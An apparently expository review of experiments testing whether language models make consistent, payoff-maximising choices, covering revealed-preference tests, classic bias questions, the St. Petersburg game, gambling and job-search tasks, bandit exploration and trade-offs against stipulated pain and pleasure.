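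The model's average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999 in all four versions. A sample of 347 people in the United States averaged between 0.963 and 0.985 on the same tasks. In the investment version, the closest to a standard non-social choice over money, 95 of the model's 100 runs contained no violations.

These results depended on the prompt format. When Chen and colleagues changed how prices were stated from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", the budgets stayed the same, but the average for the investment task fell from 0.998 to 0.901. The correlation between an asset's relative price and how much of it the model bought went from −0.98 to −0.05, so the model barely responded to prices. Offering a list of 11 possible allocations instead of a free choice lowered the average to 0.843. People's scores fell too, but by less.

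In 2025, Wang and colleagues repeated the investment task with four other models. Their standard version put one round at a time to the model, with its earlier answers still in view, and let it choose any allocation. The table gives the average CCEI for that version and for two changes of format:

| Model | Standard version | All 25 rounds in one prompt | List of 21 allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
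| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |

In comparable experiments, people's average consistency scores range from 0.881 to 0.980. The two large models were almost perfectly consistent in every format, but the two small ones fell below the human range when they had to answer all 25 rounds in a single prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that this format gives models less opportunity to reason step by step.

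OpenAI's models seem to have become more robust between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, since choosing from a list no longer led to contradictory choices. The comparison isn't exact, because the lists had different lengths and the later prompt told the model to maximise its payoff. Newer models aren't always robust, however. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both came out in 2024, and choosing from a list still made them less consistent.

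The evidence also conflicts on whether assigning the model a role changes its consistency. Neither study found an effect of age, gender or level of education, and Wang and colleagues found none for occupation either. However, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" made GARP violations considerably more common.

### Simple rules that pass

Andrews notes that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, and expects richer tests to be more demanding. With two goods, any inconsistency shows up as a direct contradiction between two rounds, but with three or more, a chooser can avoid every direct contradiction and still form a cycle across three or more rounds. GARP also forbids these longer cycles, so a test with two goods misses one kind of failure. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022) argue more generally in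 *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* that passing is informative only if the data are rich enough to rule out economically meaningful departures from the theory.

Chen and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They simulated choosers who divided their points at random, and 99.9% of them violated GARP at least once, so a model that chose at random would be very unlikely to pass.

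A model could easily pass by following a simple rule, though. If it answered "50 and 50" in every round without looking at the returns, it would score a perfect 1, because its choices would match those of someone maximising the amount of A multiplied by the amount of B. A model that put all 100 points into asset A every time would also score 1. More rounds would not expose either rule, because both are consistent however often the prices change.

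The second rule can be very costly. If A returns $0.20 per point and B returns $0.80, and each has a 50% chance of paying, the model gives up an even chance of $80 for an even chance of $20. That choice is dominated whatever the chooser's attitude to risk, but it doesn't violate GARP, because the test ignores the fact that the two assets are equally likely to pay. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter versions of the index that can penalise such choices.

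GPT-3.5 wasn't following either rule. Chen and colleagues' estimates of its preferences imply that it put about two thirds of its points into the better asset when that asset returned twice as much as the other. Their estimates for people, which exclude the least consistent participants, imply about three quarters. If the returns were $0.80 and $0.40, people would earn about $35 on average and GPT-3.5 about $33, even though people were less consistent. Putting everything into the better asset would earn $40 on average. The gap between people and GPT-3.5 almost disappears when one asset returns four times as much as the other.

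Tak and colleagues used a more demanding standard, the four axioms behind expected utility theory. One of them, independence, says that a preference between two gambles shouldn't change when both are mixed with the same third gamble. According to Andrews's summary, violations were widespread, but models that used additional reasoning tokens followed the axioms much better. Extended reasoning thus seems to make choices more consistent, as well as bringing them closer to the highest expected value.

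### Consistently giving the payoff away

When the two goods are money for oneself and money for a stranger, a model can be perfectly consistent without keeping much of the money. GPT-3.5's average CCEI in this version was 0.997. Chen and colleagues estimated the weight it gave its own payoff, on a scale where 1 is pure selfishness and 0.5 is equal concern for itself and the stranger. The model's weight was 0.512, compared with 0.735 for people.

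GPT-4o scored 0.994 on the same kind of task in the 2025 rerun. This score doesn't show whether a model maximises its own payoff, because a model that gave the stranger every point in every round would score 1. In a separate dictator game with $100, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o split the money evenly every time.

The investment version involves no stranger, but it also gives a model no way to turn down money. The two allocations had to add up to 100 points, and Wang and colleagues discarded any answer that broke this rule and asked again. A model that gave no weight to money could still get a perfect score if it divided its points consistently. In the 2022 token task, by contrast, a model could leave tokens unclaimed, and smaller models usually did.

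## Classic choice problems put to older and newer versions

In the gambles above, newer models mostly came closer to maximising expected value. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a different trend in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, which tested twelve models from 2022 to 2024 on questions that psychologists had designed to expose human biases. When asked what they would choose, newer and larger models more often answered as people typically do, but they gave more correct answers when asked what was true.

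To compare versions, the researchers chose an older large model, a newer large one and a newer small one from each of four families. Anthropic's three were Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers asked each model every question 100 times in 2024, so the results describe models that are now several generations old.

### Preferences and beliefs

Economists usually split rational choice into rational preferences and rational beliefs. Rational preferences follow expected utility theory, in which the chooser takes the option with the highest average utility, and rational beliefs follow the laws of probability. Six of the sixteen questions tested preferences and ten tested beliefs.

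One of the preference questions is a pair that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979:

- You have been given $1,000. Choose between an even chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure gain of $500.
- You have been given $2,000. Choose between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500.

Most people take the sure $500 in the first question and the gamble in the second. But the final sums are the same in both. The sure option leaves the chooser with $1,500, and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000. If the chooser already owns w, both questions compare U(w + 1,500) with ½U(w + 1,000) + ½U(w + 2,000), so no utility function of final wealth can explain strictly preferring the sure option in one question and the gamble in the other.

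Kahneman and Tversky explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Winning $1,000 feels less than twice as good as winning $500, which favours the sure gain, and losing $1,000 likewise feels less than twice as bad as losing $500, which favours the gamble when both options are losses.

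Bini and colleagues counted the reversal as human-like and choosing the sure option both times as rational. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the reversal in all 100 trials, while Llama 3 70B chose the sure option both times in every trial.

Belief questions have a correct answer. In one, a large hospital has about 45 births a day and a small one has about 15. The model has to say which hospital had more days over a year on which more than 60% of the babies born were boys. The answer is the small hospital, because small samples vary more. If boys and girls are equally likely, the small hospital would have about 55 such days and the large one about 25.

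### Opposite trends

The Claude models show the preference trend most clearly. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. The Gemini models show the belief trend. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to two of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

Bini and colleagues also ran regressions across all four families. The table gives the changes in percentage points, after allowing for differences between families:

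| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer large model against older model | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Newer large model against newer small model | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 22-point rise. But the preference results come from only six questions, and even though each was asked 100 times, other questions might have shown a different trend.

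The comparison by size is also doubtful for OpenAI. The study treats GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, but OpenAI released it a year later and hasn't disclosed its size. GPT-4o also scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of general knowledge.

Model size alone can't explain the trends, so something else that changed between generations must also have mattered. By the paper's unofficial estimates, Claude 3 Haiku has about a tenth as many parameters as Claude 2, yet it gave human-like answers to more of the preference questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than Gemini 1.0 Pro on the belief questions, though it is probably smaller.

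### What the human-like answers cost

A human-like answer can still maximise expected payoff. In the Kahneman and Tversky pair of problems, every option has an expected final sum of $1,500, so a chooser who cares only about expected value can answer either way. The table shows how often the four newer large models gave the human-like answer to each preference question, and whether that answer has a lower expected payoff than the alternative.

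| Question | Human-like answer | Lower expected payoff? | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $1,000 and $2,000 pair | Sure gain, then gamble | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | Turn it down | Yes, by $5 | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| 0.1% chance of $5,000 or a sure $5, then the same as losses | Gamble, then sure loss | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
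| Five-minute drive to save $5 on a $15 or a $125 calculator | Drive only for the cheaper one | Depends on the value of time | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bet on an urn with known or unknown odds | Known odds both times | No, if neither colour is likelier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $100 today or $110 tomorrow, then the same a month later | $100 today, $110 later | Yes, by $10 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

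The human-like answer clearly pays less in only two of the six questions, the $110 bet and the choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. GPT-4 never gave the human-like answer to these two, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually did. GPT-4 did give mostly human-like answers to three of the other four. The preference trend therefore partly reflects changes in how models choose between options of equal value, and it is weaker evidence of a falling maximisation rate than the regressions suggest.

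### Why newer models looked more human

Bini and colleagues conjecture that training for newer, larger models relied more on reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people prefer answers that match their own attitudes to risk, this training could pass those attitudes on to the models. More data and computing power would help the models answer belief questions correctly.

The study didn't test this conjecture. All twelve models, including the older ones, had some training on human feedback, so the conjecture requires that the amount or effect of that training differed between models, which the researchers couldn't measure. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites earlier work showing that tuning a model to follow instructions can introduce biases. That makes the conjecture plausible, but it doesn't show that this happened with these models.

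Another possible explanation is that the models remember published answers to these questions, which are famous and which the researchers kept close to the original wording. Textbooks give the correct answers to the belief questions, but for the preference questions they mainly report what most people choose. A model that remembered more of this literature would answer the belief questions correctly more often, and would more often choose what most people choose on the preference questions.

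Two further tasks used charts that the models are unlikely to have memorised. In the first, models saw a series of numbers and forecast the next ones. The smaller models tended to overestimate how long past movements would persist, as people do, while the larger ones were close to correct. This result supports the trend in the models' beliefs.

The evidence from the second task is less convincing. Models saw a stock's price chart and decided how many of 1,000 units to invest. People invest more when the chart's most eye-catching movements are gains. Bini and colleagues report that larger models were more human-like here, but the published coefficients imply that only Claude 3 Opus invested more in such stocks. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro invested slightly less, although the effect was weaker than in their smaller counterparts.

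The answer format may also have mattered, since the prompts for the classic questions asked for the choice before the explanation. The models had to label their reasoning as intuitive or analytical. On the preference questions, answers labelled analytical were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. The label came after the choice, so it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

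Telling a model to be rational made little difference. Asking it, in one added sentence, to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility theory raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by 4.3 percentage points. Asking it to answer as a real-world retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points.

Longer advice didn't help. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to three of the preference questions did not reliably improve on the single sentence. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. The researchers suspect information overload, but the summary also showed the model the typical human answers, which could have made it more likely to repeat them.

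### After reasoning training

Some of the human-like answers disappear in models that reason before they answer. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B 50-50 gambles with possible gains and losses of $5 to $14. With reasoning on, the model mostly accepted when the gain exceeded the loss and refused when it didn't, with little sign of loss aversion. A model that chose this way would accept the $110 bet that Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually turned down. Without reasoning, some models appeared more willing to gamble as the possible loss grew, which makes no sense as a preference.

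Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models' choices also change little between gain and loss wording. The choices of models that answer directly still change. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) described the same outcomes either as amounts saved or as amounts lost. One scenario offered a choice between saving $200,000 of a $600,000 fund for certain and a gamble that would save all or none of it, while the others involved lives, equipment and forest. Loss wording lowered the share of safe choices for every model, with the smallest drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash (27 percentage points) and the largest for Llama 4 Maverick (79). The drop was 41 points for GPT-4o and 62 for the newer GPT-4.1, so a later release isn't necessarily more consistent.

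Reading more about the options reduced the effect in most of these models. When the models could open four cards with further details, GPT-4.1's gap shrank to 4 points, though GPT-4o-mini's was still 66. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so the cards may have shrunk the gap by making the safe option look better, not by making the wording matter less.

Other human-like patterns persist when models reason. One is the preference for known odds, which was stronger in the models Tak and colleagues tested than it typically is in people. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* also cites a study in which two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were less affected than other models by whether a choice was worded as a gain or a loss, but showed no comparable improvement on other biases.

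People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it, but the reasoning models in Tak and colleagues' study did the opposite when they priced items such as a mug or an umbrella. Like a cycle of preferences, this could cost a model money. If it would pay $12 for a mug and sell it for $10, a trader could sell it the mug and buy it back for a profit of $2. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to quote fair prices instead of looking after their own interests.

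The small Qwen3-4B also required less compensation for waiting as the delay grew, which makes little sense if the goal is to make money. Qwen3-8B required more compensation for longer delays, as expected.

In an even simpler published example, Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30 and allowed "Indifferent" as an answer. With no emotion added to the prompt, the model's working included both the fact that $30 is more and the line "I can't actually receive money", and its final answer was "Indifferent". Its final answer was the same when the prompt told it to act angry. When the researchers instead altered its internal activity to make it respond angrily, it chose the $30. These single examples don't show how often this happens, but they do show that a model can correctly identify the larger sum in its working and still not choose it.

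The most capable models can still show human-like caution. Mikaelson and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a choice about its own autonomy. It could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10, which averages 45. In the published example, it calculated the average and still took the 14, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash only compared the averages in their examples. Opus 5 rejected the idea that it should maximise the number in the prompt, so its choice isn't a contradiction like the reversal in the Kahneman and Tversky pair.

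### A game with infinite expected value

In the St. Petersburg game, a much older problem, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance of first getting heads on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value. The expected value is therefore infinite, yet people will pay only a small sum to play.

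In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models dating from December 2024 to April 2026 to state the most they would pay. Extended reasoning was off for nearly all of them. At the higher of two temperature settings, 26 models named a finite sum, and the median was $10, which looks like human caution.

The researchers then capped the game at 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars if heads never came up. This makes the expected value 20 × $1 + $1 = $21. At the same temperature, they classed 26 of the 28 models as following the mathematical limit, which here meant offering either exactly $21 or an infinite sum.

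The original game pays the same as the shortened one if heads comes up within 20 tosses and at least twice as much if it doesn't, so nobody who wants more money should pay more for the shortened version. But the published figures imply that at least 11 models offered $10 or less for the original and $21 or more for the shortened game.

A low bid for the original can be sensible, because no one could pay an unlimited prize. If the other side could pay at most 2²⁰ dollars, or about $1 million, the original would also be worth $21. A model that reasoned this way would bid about the same for both games. More likely, many models gave a conventional small number when the calculation had no usable answer, and gave the calculated value when it did.

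In another version, the prompt gave the player either $100 or $10,000 to spend. Huang and colleagues classed 13 of the 28 models as bidding the full $10,000 or an infinite sum. Paying $10,000 for one game loses money unless the first 13 tosses are all tails, a 1 in 8,192 chance. Expected value supports that bid, but hardly anyone who cared about their own money would make it.

The study also roughly tests the conjecture about human feedback, because it compares three Qwen models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the bids in 25 of 48 comparisons at the lower temperature and 20 of 48 at the higher one. The number of human-like response patterns, out of 42, rose from 2 to 5 at the lower temperature but fell from 3 to 1 at the higher one. Tuning therefore made these models somewhat more cautious but did not reliably make them choose as people do. Because instruction tuning covers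 more than human feedback, a proper test would put Bini and colleagues' six preference questions to the same model immediately before and after the human-feedback stage of its training.

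## Choices in sequence: gambling tasks and job search

In most of the tasks so far, the prompt contained everything needed to work out the best option, though some prompts listed past payoffs instead of odds. In other tasks, the player has to learn the payoffs by trial and error or plan several steps ahead, so it can try to maximise its payoff and still fail.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 360 people at two Chinese universities on three psychological tests. They disguised the tests as games about treasure chests, in case the models remembered the originals. The models wrote out their reasons before each choice. The people earned more money if they scored more points.

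### Three tests and their scores

- In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player draws from one of four decks in each of 80 rounds. Every card brings a reward, and some also bring a penalty. Decks A and B pay larger rewards but lose points over every ten cards, while C and D pay smaller rewards and gain points. The player knows only that some decks are worse than others.
- In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many there are of each, guesses the colour and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of its score. A correct guess wins the amount of the bet, and a wrong one loses it. The score returns to 100 after every eight rounds, and there are 64 rounds.
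- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player matches items to cards by colour, shape or number, without knowing which of these counts. The rule changes without notice after eight correct matches in a row. This test also has 64 rounds.

The table shows how far each model's average score was above or below the human average, in standard deviations. The last column gives the share of draws from the two good Iowa decks in the final ten rounds. People drew from those decks 62% of the time in the same rounds.

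| Model | Iowa | Cambridge | Wisconsin | Good Iowa decks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 | 71% |
| o4-mini | +2.4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +2.5 | +0.7 | +0.9 | 97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +2.0 | −0.5 | +0.9 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.5 | +1.0 | −0.3 | 97% |

All the differences are statistically significant except GPT-4o's in the Cambridge task and DeepSeek-R1's in the Wisconsin task. In the Iowa task, every model except GPT-4o came close to two standard computer strategies for learning which option pays best.

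### Why the models learned the decks faster

Li and colleagues fitted a learning model to the Iowa choices. It gives each deck j a running value E, which changes after round t according to

E_j(t) = A × E_j(t − 1) + u(t),

where u(t) is how good or bad the latest outcome felt. The last term applies only to the deck the player has just drawn from.

In this equation, A measures how much of a past outcome's weight carries over from one round to the next, although the paper calls it a learning rate. The median estimate is 0.70 for people and 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1. After ten rounds, an outcome therefore keeps 0.70¹⁰, or about 3%, of its original weight for a person and about 80% for DeepSeek-R1. The figure is about 22% for GPT-4o, the weakest of the five models on this task.

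This difference may come from the prompt as much as from the models. Every prompt listed all the earlier choices with their rewards and penalties, while people saw each round's result and a running total, and had to remember the rest. People with a printed record of their draws might have learned faster too.

People and models also differed in how strongly they responded to large outcomes. In the fitted estimates, a penalty ten times as large counted only about twice as much for people, but about nine times as much for GPT-4o. People's weaker response makes a deck with rare, heavy penalties look better to them than it is. A player that remembers every outcome and values points almost in proportion to their number will find the good decks quickly, whatever its reasons for playing.

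Near the end of the task, people drew about equally from the two good decks, C and D. Claude took 88% of its cards from D, which has rare, large penalties, while o4-mini took 80% from C, which has smaller, more frequent ones. The two decks pay the same in the long run, so these different choices led to about the same total earnings.

In the Wisconsin task, most errors by every model except DeepSeek-R1 came from applying the old rule after it had changed, while people made more errors that fitted no rule. Even a perfect player can't avoid an error when the rule changes without notice, so this pattern is closer to the ideal than people's.

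### The right colour and a small bet

In the Cambridge task, all five models picked the more common colour nearly every time, so their decision quality was near perfect by the usual measure. People picked it less reliably, especially when the split was 6 to 4. But Gemini still scored lower than people because it usually bet less than 30% of its points.

Betting 95% on the more common colour every time has the highest expected value, since even a 6-to-4 split favours the player. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came close, betting around 90% whatever the split. Claude bet more than 60% and GPT-4o generally less than 50%. People bet about 25% at 6 to 4 and much more when the odds were better.

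Always betting 95% is extremely risky, though. Suppose each of the eight possible splits, from 1:9 to 9:1, comes up once before the score resets. A player who starts with 100 points then finishes with about 2,060 on average, but more than 90% of that average comes from the 9% of cases in which all eight guesses are right. In about 64% of cases, the player finishes with fewer than 14 points.

A player whose utility is the logarithm of its points should bet a share 2p − 1 of them, where p is the chance of guessing correctly. That share is 20% at odds of 6 to 4 and 80% at 9 to 1, which resembles what people bet. Li and colleagues treat the models' failure to adjust their bets as a deficiency, but a player that cares only about expected points has no reason to adjust them.

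The fitted parameters for this task need some care. The table gives the median estimates:

| Player | Risk aversion | Probability distortion | Choice consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.4 | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 513 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| o4-mini | 0.009 | 5.0 | 44.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.36 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 693 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.002 | 4.9 | 65.0 |

The risk-aversion figures distinguish bold players from cautious ones, but they aren't proportional to caution. At a score of 100, raising the parameter above about 1 hardly changes the bets that the formula predicts, so Gemini isn't a hundred times as cautious as a person. Choice consistency measures how reliably a player makes the bet with the highest value under the formula. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were more consistent than people, and the other three models were less consistent.

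Li and colleagues interpret the high distortion figures as a sign that models see likely events as even likelier than they are. But their formula uses one number both for how probable a player thinks a colour is and for how often the player picks it. If six of the ten boxes are red and the player has no colour bias, this number is

0.6^α / (0.6^α + 0.4^α),

where α is the distortion. It is 60% when α is 1 and 88% when α is 5, the highest value allowed. A player that knows the odds perfectly and always picks the likelier colour would also get an α of 5. The models' estimates are close to that limit, so they may just show that the models picked the better colour every time.

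### When to accept a job

Cook and colleagues gave some of the open models from their allocation games a job-search task in which patience matters. In the basic version, the model is an unemployed worker who receives a fixed benefit and one job offer each day. The worker can accept the offer, earning that wage every day from then on but giving up the benefit, or reject it, collect the benefit and see a new offer the next day. The prompt includes the average and spread of the offers, the daily chance of dying, and an instruction to maximise lifetime income.

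The best strategy is to accept any offer above a certain wage, known as the reservation wage. Suppose the benefit is $40, offers of $60, $80 and $100 are equally likely, and the worker has a 10% chance of dying each day. A job then lasts ten days on average, so the $100 job is worth $1,000. If the worker holds out for that job, the value V of rejecting today's offer is

V = 40 + 0.9 × (⅓ × 1,000 + ⅔ × V),

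which gives V = $850. A job worth $850 pays $85 a day, so the reservation wage is $85. The worker should turn down $80, even though it is twice the benefit. If the daily chance of dying were 40%, the reservation wage would be only $65 and the worker should take the $80.

Cook and colleagues presented models with many offers in each scenario and looked for the wage at which each model switched from rejecting to accepting. Google's Gemma 3, the largest model in this part of the study, had a clear switching point in nearly every scenario, while the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer.

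Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the unemployment benefit. This choice is dominated even for an impatient worker, because never taking a job pays more from the first day. The two reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 accepted such offers more often than the ordinary version, although reasoning models had done better than conversational ones on simple gambles.

The models' switching points rose with the benefit and the average wage, as they should. But the published regression shows no significant effect of the chance of dying for seven of the eight models, and for OLMo 2 the switching point rose when death became more likely, although it should have fallen. The models seem to have compared each offer with the benefit and a typical wage without properly working out how long they could expect to keep the job.

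From each switching point, the researchers estimated a discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar received tomorrow, setting aside the chance of dying before then. A worker who follows the instruction to maximise lifetime income should have a factor of 1. The models averaged between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, a dollar received in ten days is worth about 11 cents today.

The estimates changed with the story, so it is hard to call this impatience. In two other versions, the model was a seller deciding whether to accept an offer, for a good in one and a financial asset in the other. Between the job version and the asset version, the typical factor implied by the regression fell from about 0.82 to 0.58 for Gemma 3 and rose from about 0.20 to 0.58 for Phi 4.

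The study also includes two successive releases, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. Version 3.2 was less patient than 3.1 in the role of a worker (0.47 against 0.64) but more patient in the role of an asset owner (0.32 against 0.18). Whether it came closer to maximising its payoff therefore depends on how the task is worded.

### Successive OpenAI models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, tested a longer series of releases: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model played 30 sessions of 90 choices between a guaranteed outcome and a 50-50 gamble, and was told to maximise its points. It saw the result after each choice, but the prompt stated all the odds and payoffs, so there was little to learn.

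GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gambled about equally often. GPT-4o gambled more, and GPT-4.1 gambled more still, reaching the human rate. A player that always chose the option with the higher expected value would have gambled 55% of the time, but a model could also reach 55% by taking the wrong gambles, so the gambling rate is less informative than two other trends. The models' choices became less random with every release, and their loss aversion fell from high in GPT-3.5 to none in GPT-4.1. Both trends fit the rise in maximisation among OpenAI's models on single gambles.

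*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) covers two generations of models from each of two developers on a task with unknown payoffs. GPT-4 lost less to poor choices than GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 or Gemini 1.5, and explicit advice in the prompt helped. All four models are now several generations old.

### Settling on an option too soon

A player who doesn't know the payoffs has to split its choices between trying the options and using the one that looks best. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, posed this problem as a choice between two planets, X and Y, each of which might yield gold on any visit. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 each played 200 games of 100 rounds, answering each round with a single letter.

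When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models did very well. At a temperature of zero, they chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds. The best scores were about 73 to 74 rewards, while always choosing X would earn 75 on average.

But the models almost always started with X anyway, and it was the better planet. When both planets paid 25% of the time, the models made at least four fifths of their visits to one planet in at least 90% of the games at zero temperature. This habit didn't lower their payoffs, since the planets were equally good. But it suggests that the models reached such high rates in the other version partly because their default choice happened to be right. Wang, Ward and Zhang didn't test this by running a version in which Y was the better planet.

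*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had a model delegate a task in each of 50 rounds to one of two other agents, one of which was better. The models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds and stayed with it. Without a lucky start, this could be the worse agent, as it was in many games. An average over all the games would hide this, because few individual games were close to that average.

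Size seems to affect exploration, at least among small models. In preliminary tests for *Semantic Bandits* (2026), two models with 8 billion parameters explored too little to be useful, while Qwen3-14B did about as well as Qwen3-32B.

### Collecting evidence and using it

Low scores on these tasks can come from collecting the wrong evidence or from drawing the wrong conclusion. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues designed a game that measures the two separately (*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, 2026). One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and is scored only on its final answer about which button is biased.

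A perfect player would be right in 67.8% of games. To separate the causes of a player's shortfall, the researchers calculated how often it would have been right if it had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence it collected. Any gap between that rate and 67.8% comes from the player's button presses, and the rest of the shortfall comes from its reasoning about the results.

| Player | Lost through choice of buttons | Lost through conclusions |
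|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

After these losses, people succeed about 60.5% of the time and the models about 59.8%, although their main weaknesses differ. For the eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, the higher setting reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 points and the loss from poor button choices by 3.0 points.

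The best strategy in this task is to keep pressing whichever available button currently looks most likely to be biased. The models did this less often than people, spreading their presses too widely. In the planet game they had the opposite weakness and settled too quickly, so advice to explore more could help a model in that game but hurt it in this task.

A low maximisation rate in gambling and job search tasks could reflect poor exploration, poor planning or caution, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart. None of them implies that a model is indifferent to the payoff. To find the cause, an experimenter has to vary one demand of the task at a time, for example by giving the model the evidence it failed to collect and checking whether it then picks the best option.

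## Points against stipulated pain and pleasure

A model may turn down the highest-scoring option even when there is nothing to learn, plan or calculate. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), nine models played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. All nine picked 3 in all 50 runs. But when the researchers added to the prompt that picking 3 would bring momentary pain, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro never picked it, even if the pain was only 1 on a scale of 0 to 10.

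Nobody else gains or loses points in this game, and the control runs show that every model could find the largest payoff. Most models still gave up that payoff in many of the other runs.

### One round of the game

The prompt explains the points and then sets the goal, which is "to select a number which maximizes points". A sentence beginning with "However" attaches the pain to option 3, and the prompt ends by asking for a single digit. With pain at level 6, the options are:

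| Reply | Points | Described pain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 2 | None |
| 3 | 3 | 6 out of 10 |

Reply 2 dominates reply 1. Choosing 2 over 3 gives up one point to avoid the pain, even though 3 is the right answer under the stated goal at any level of pain. In this round, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose 2 in 49 of 50 runs.

In the pleasure version, option 3 has no drawback, but option 2 comes with pleasure. The researchers described the intensity either with a number from 1 to 10 or with one of eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" (for pain) or "exhilarating" (for pleasure). Each model played 50 rounds at each level in each version, for a total of 1,800 rounds plus the control.

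Keeling and colleagues adapted the method from animal research. In one experiment they cite, hermit crabs abandoned good shells at an average shock of 17.7 volts and poor shells at 15 volts, which suggests that the crabs weighed the shock against the shell's quality. The crabs received real shocks, but the models' pain and points exist only in the prompt.

### Results by model

The published counts give these maximisation rates, averaged over all intensities and with refusals counted as failures:

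| Model | Pain in numbers | Pain in words | Pleasure in numbers | Pleasure in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Command R+ | 55% | 74% | 41% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 5% | 49% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 12% | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6% | 0% | 3% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 96% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
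| PaLM 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The averages hide some sharp switches. The next table shows how often four of the models took the three points as the numerical pain rating rose:

| Model | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 30% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 40% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Command R+ | 98% | 98% | 86% | 24% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% | 68% |

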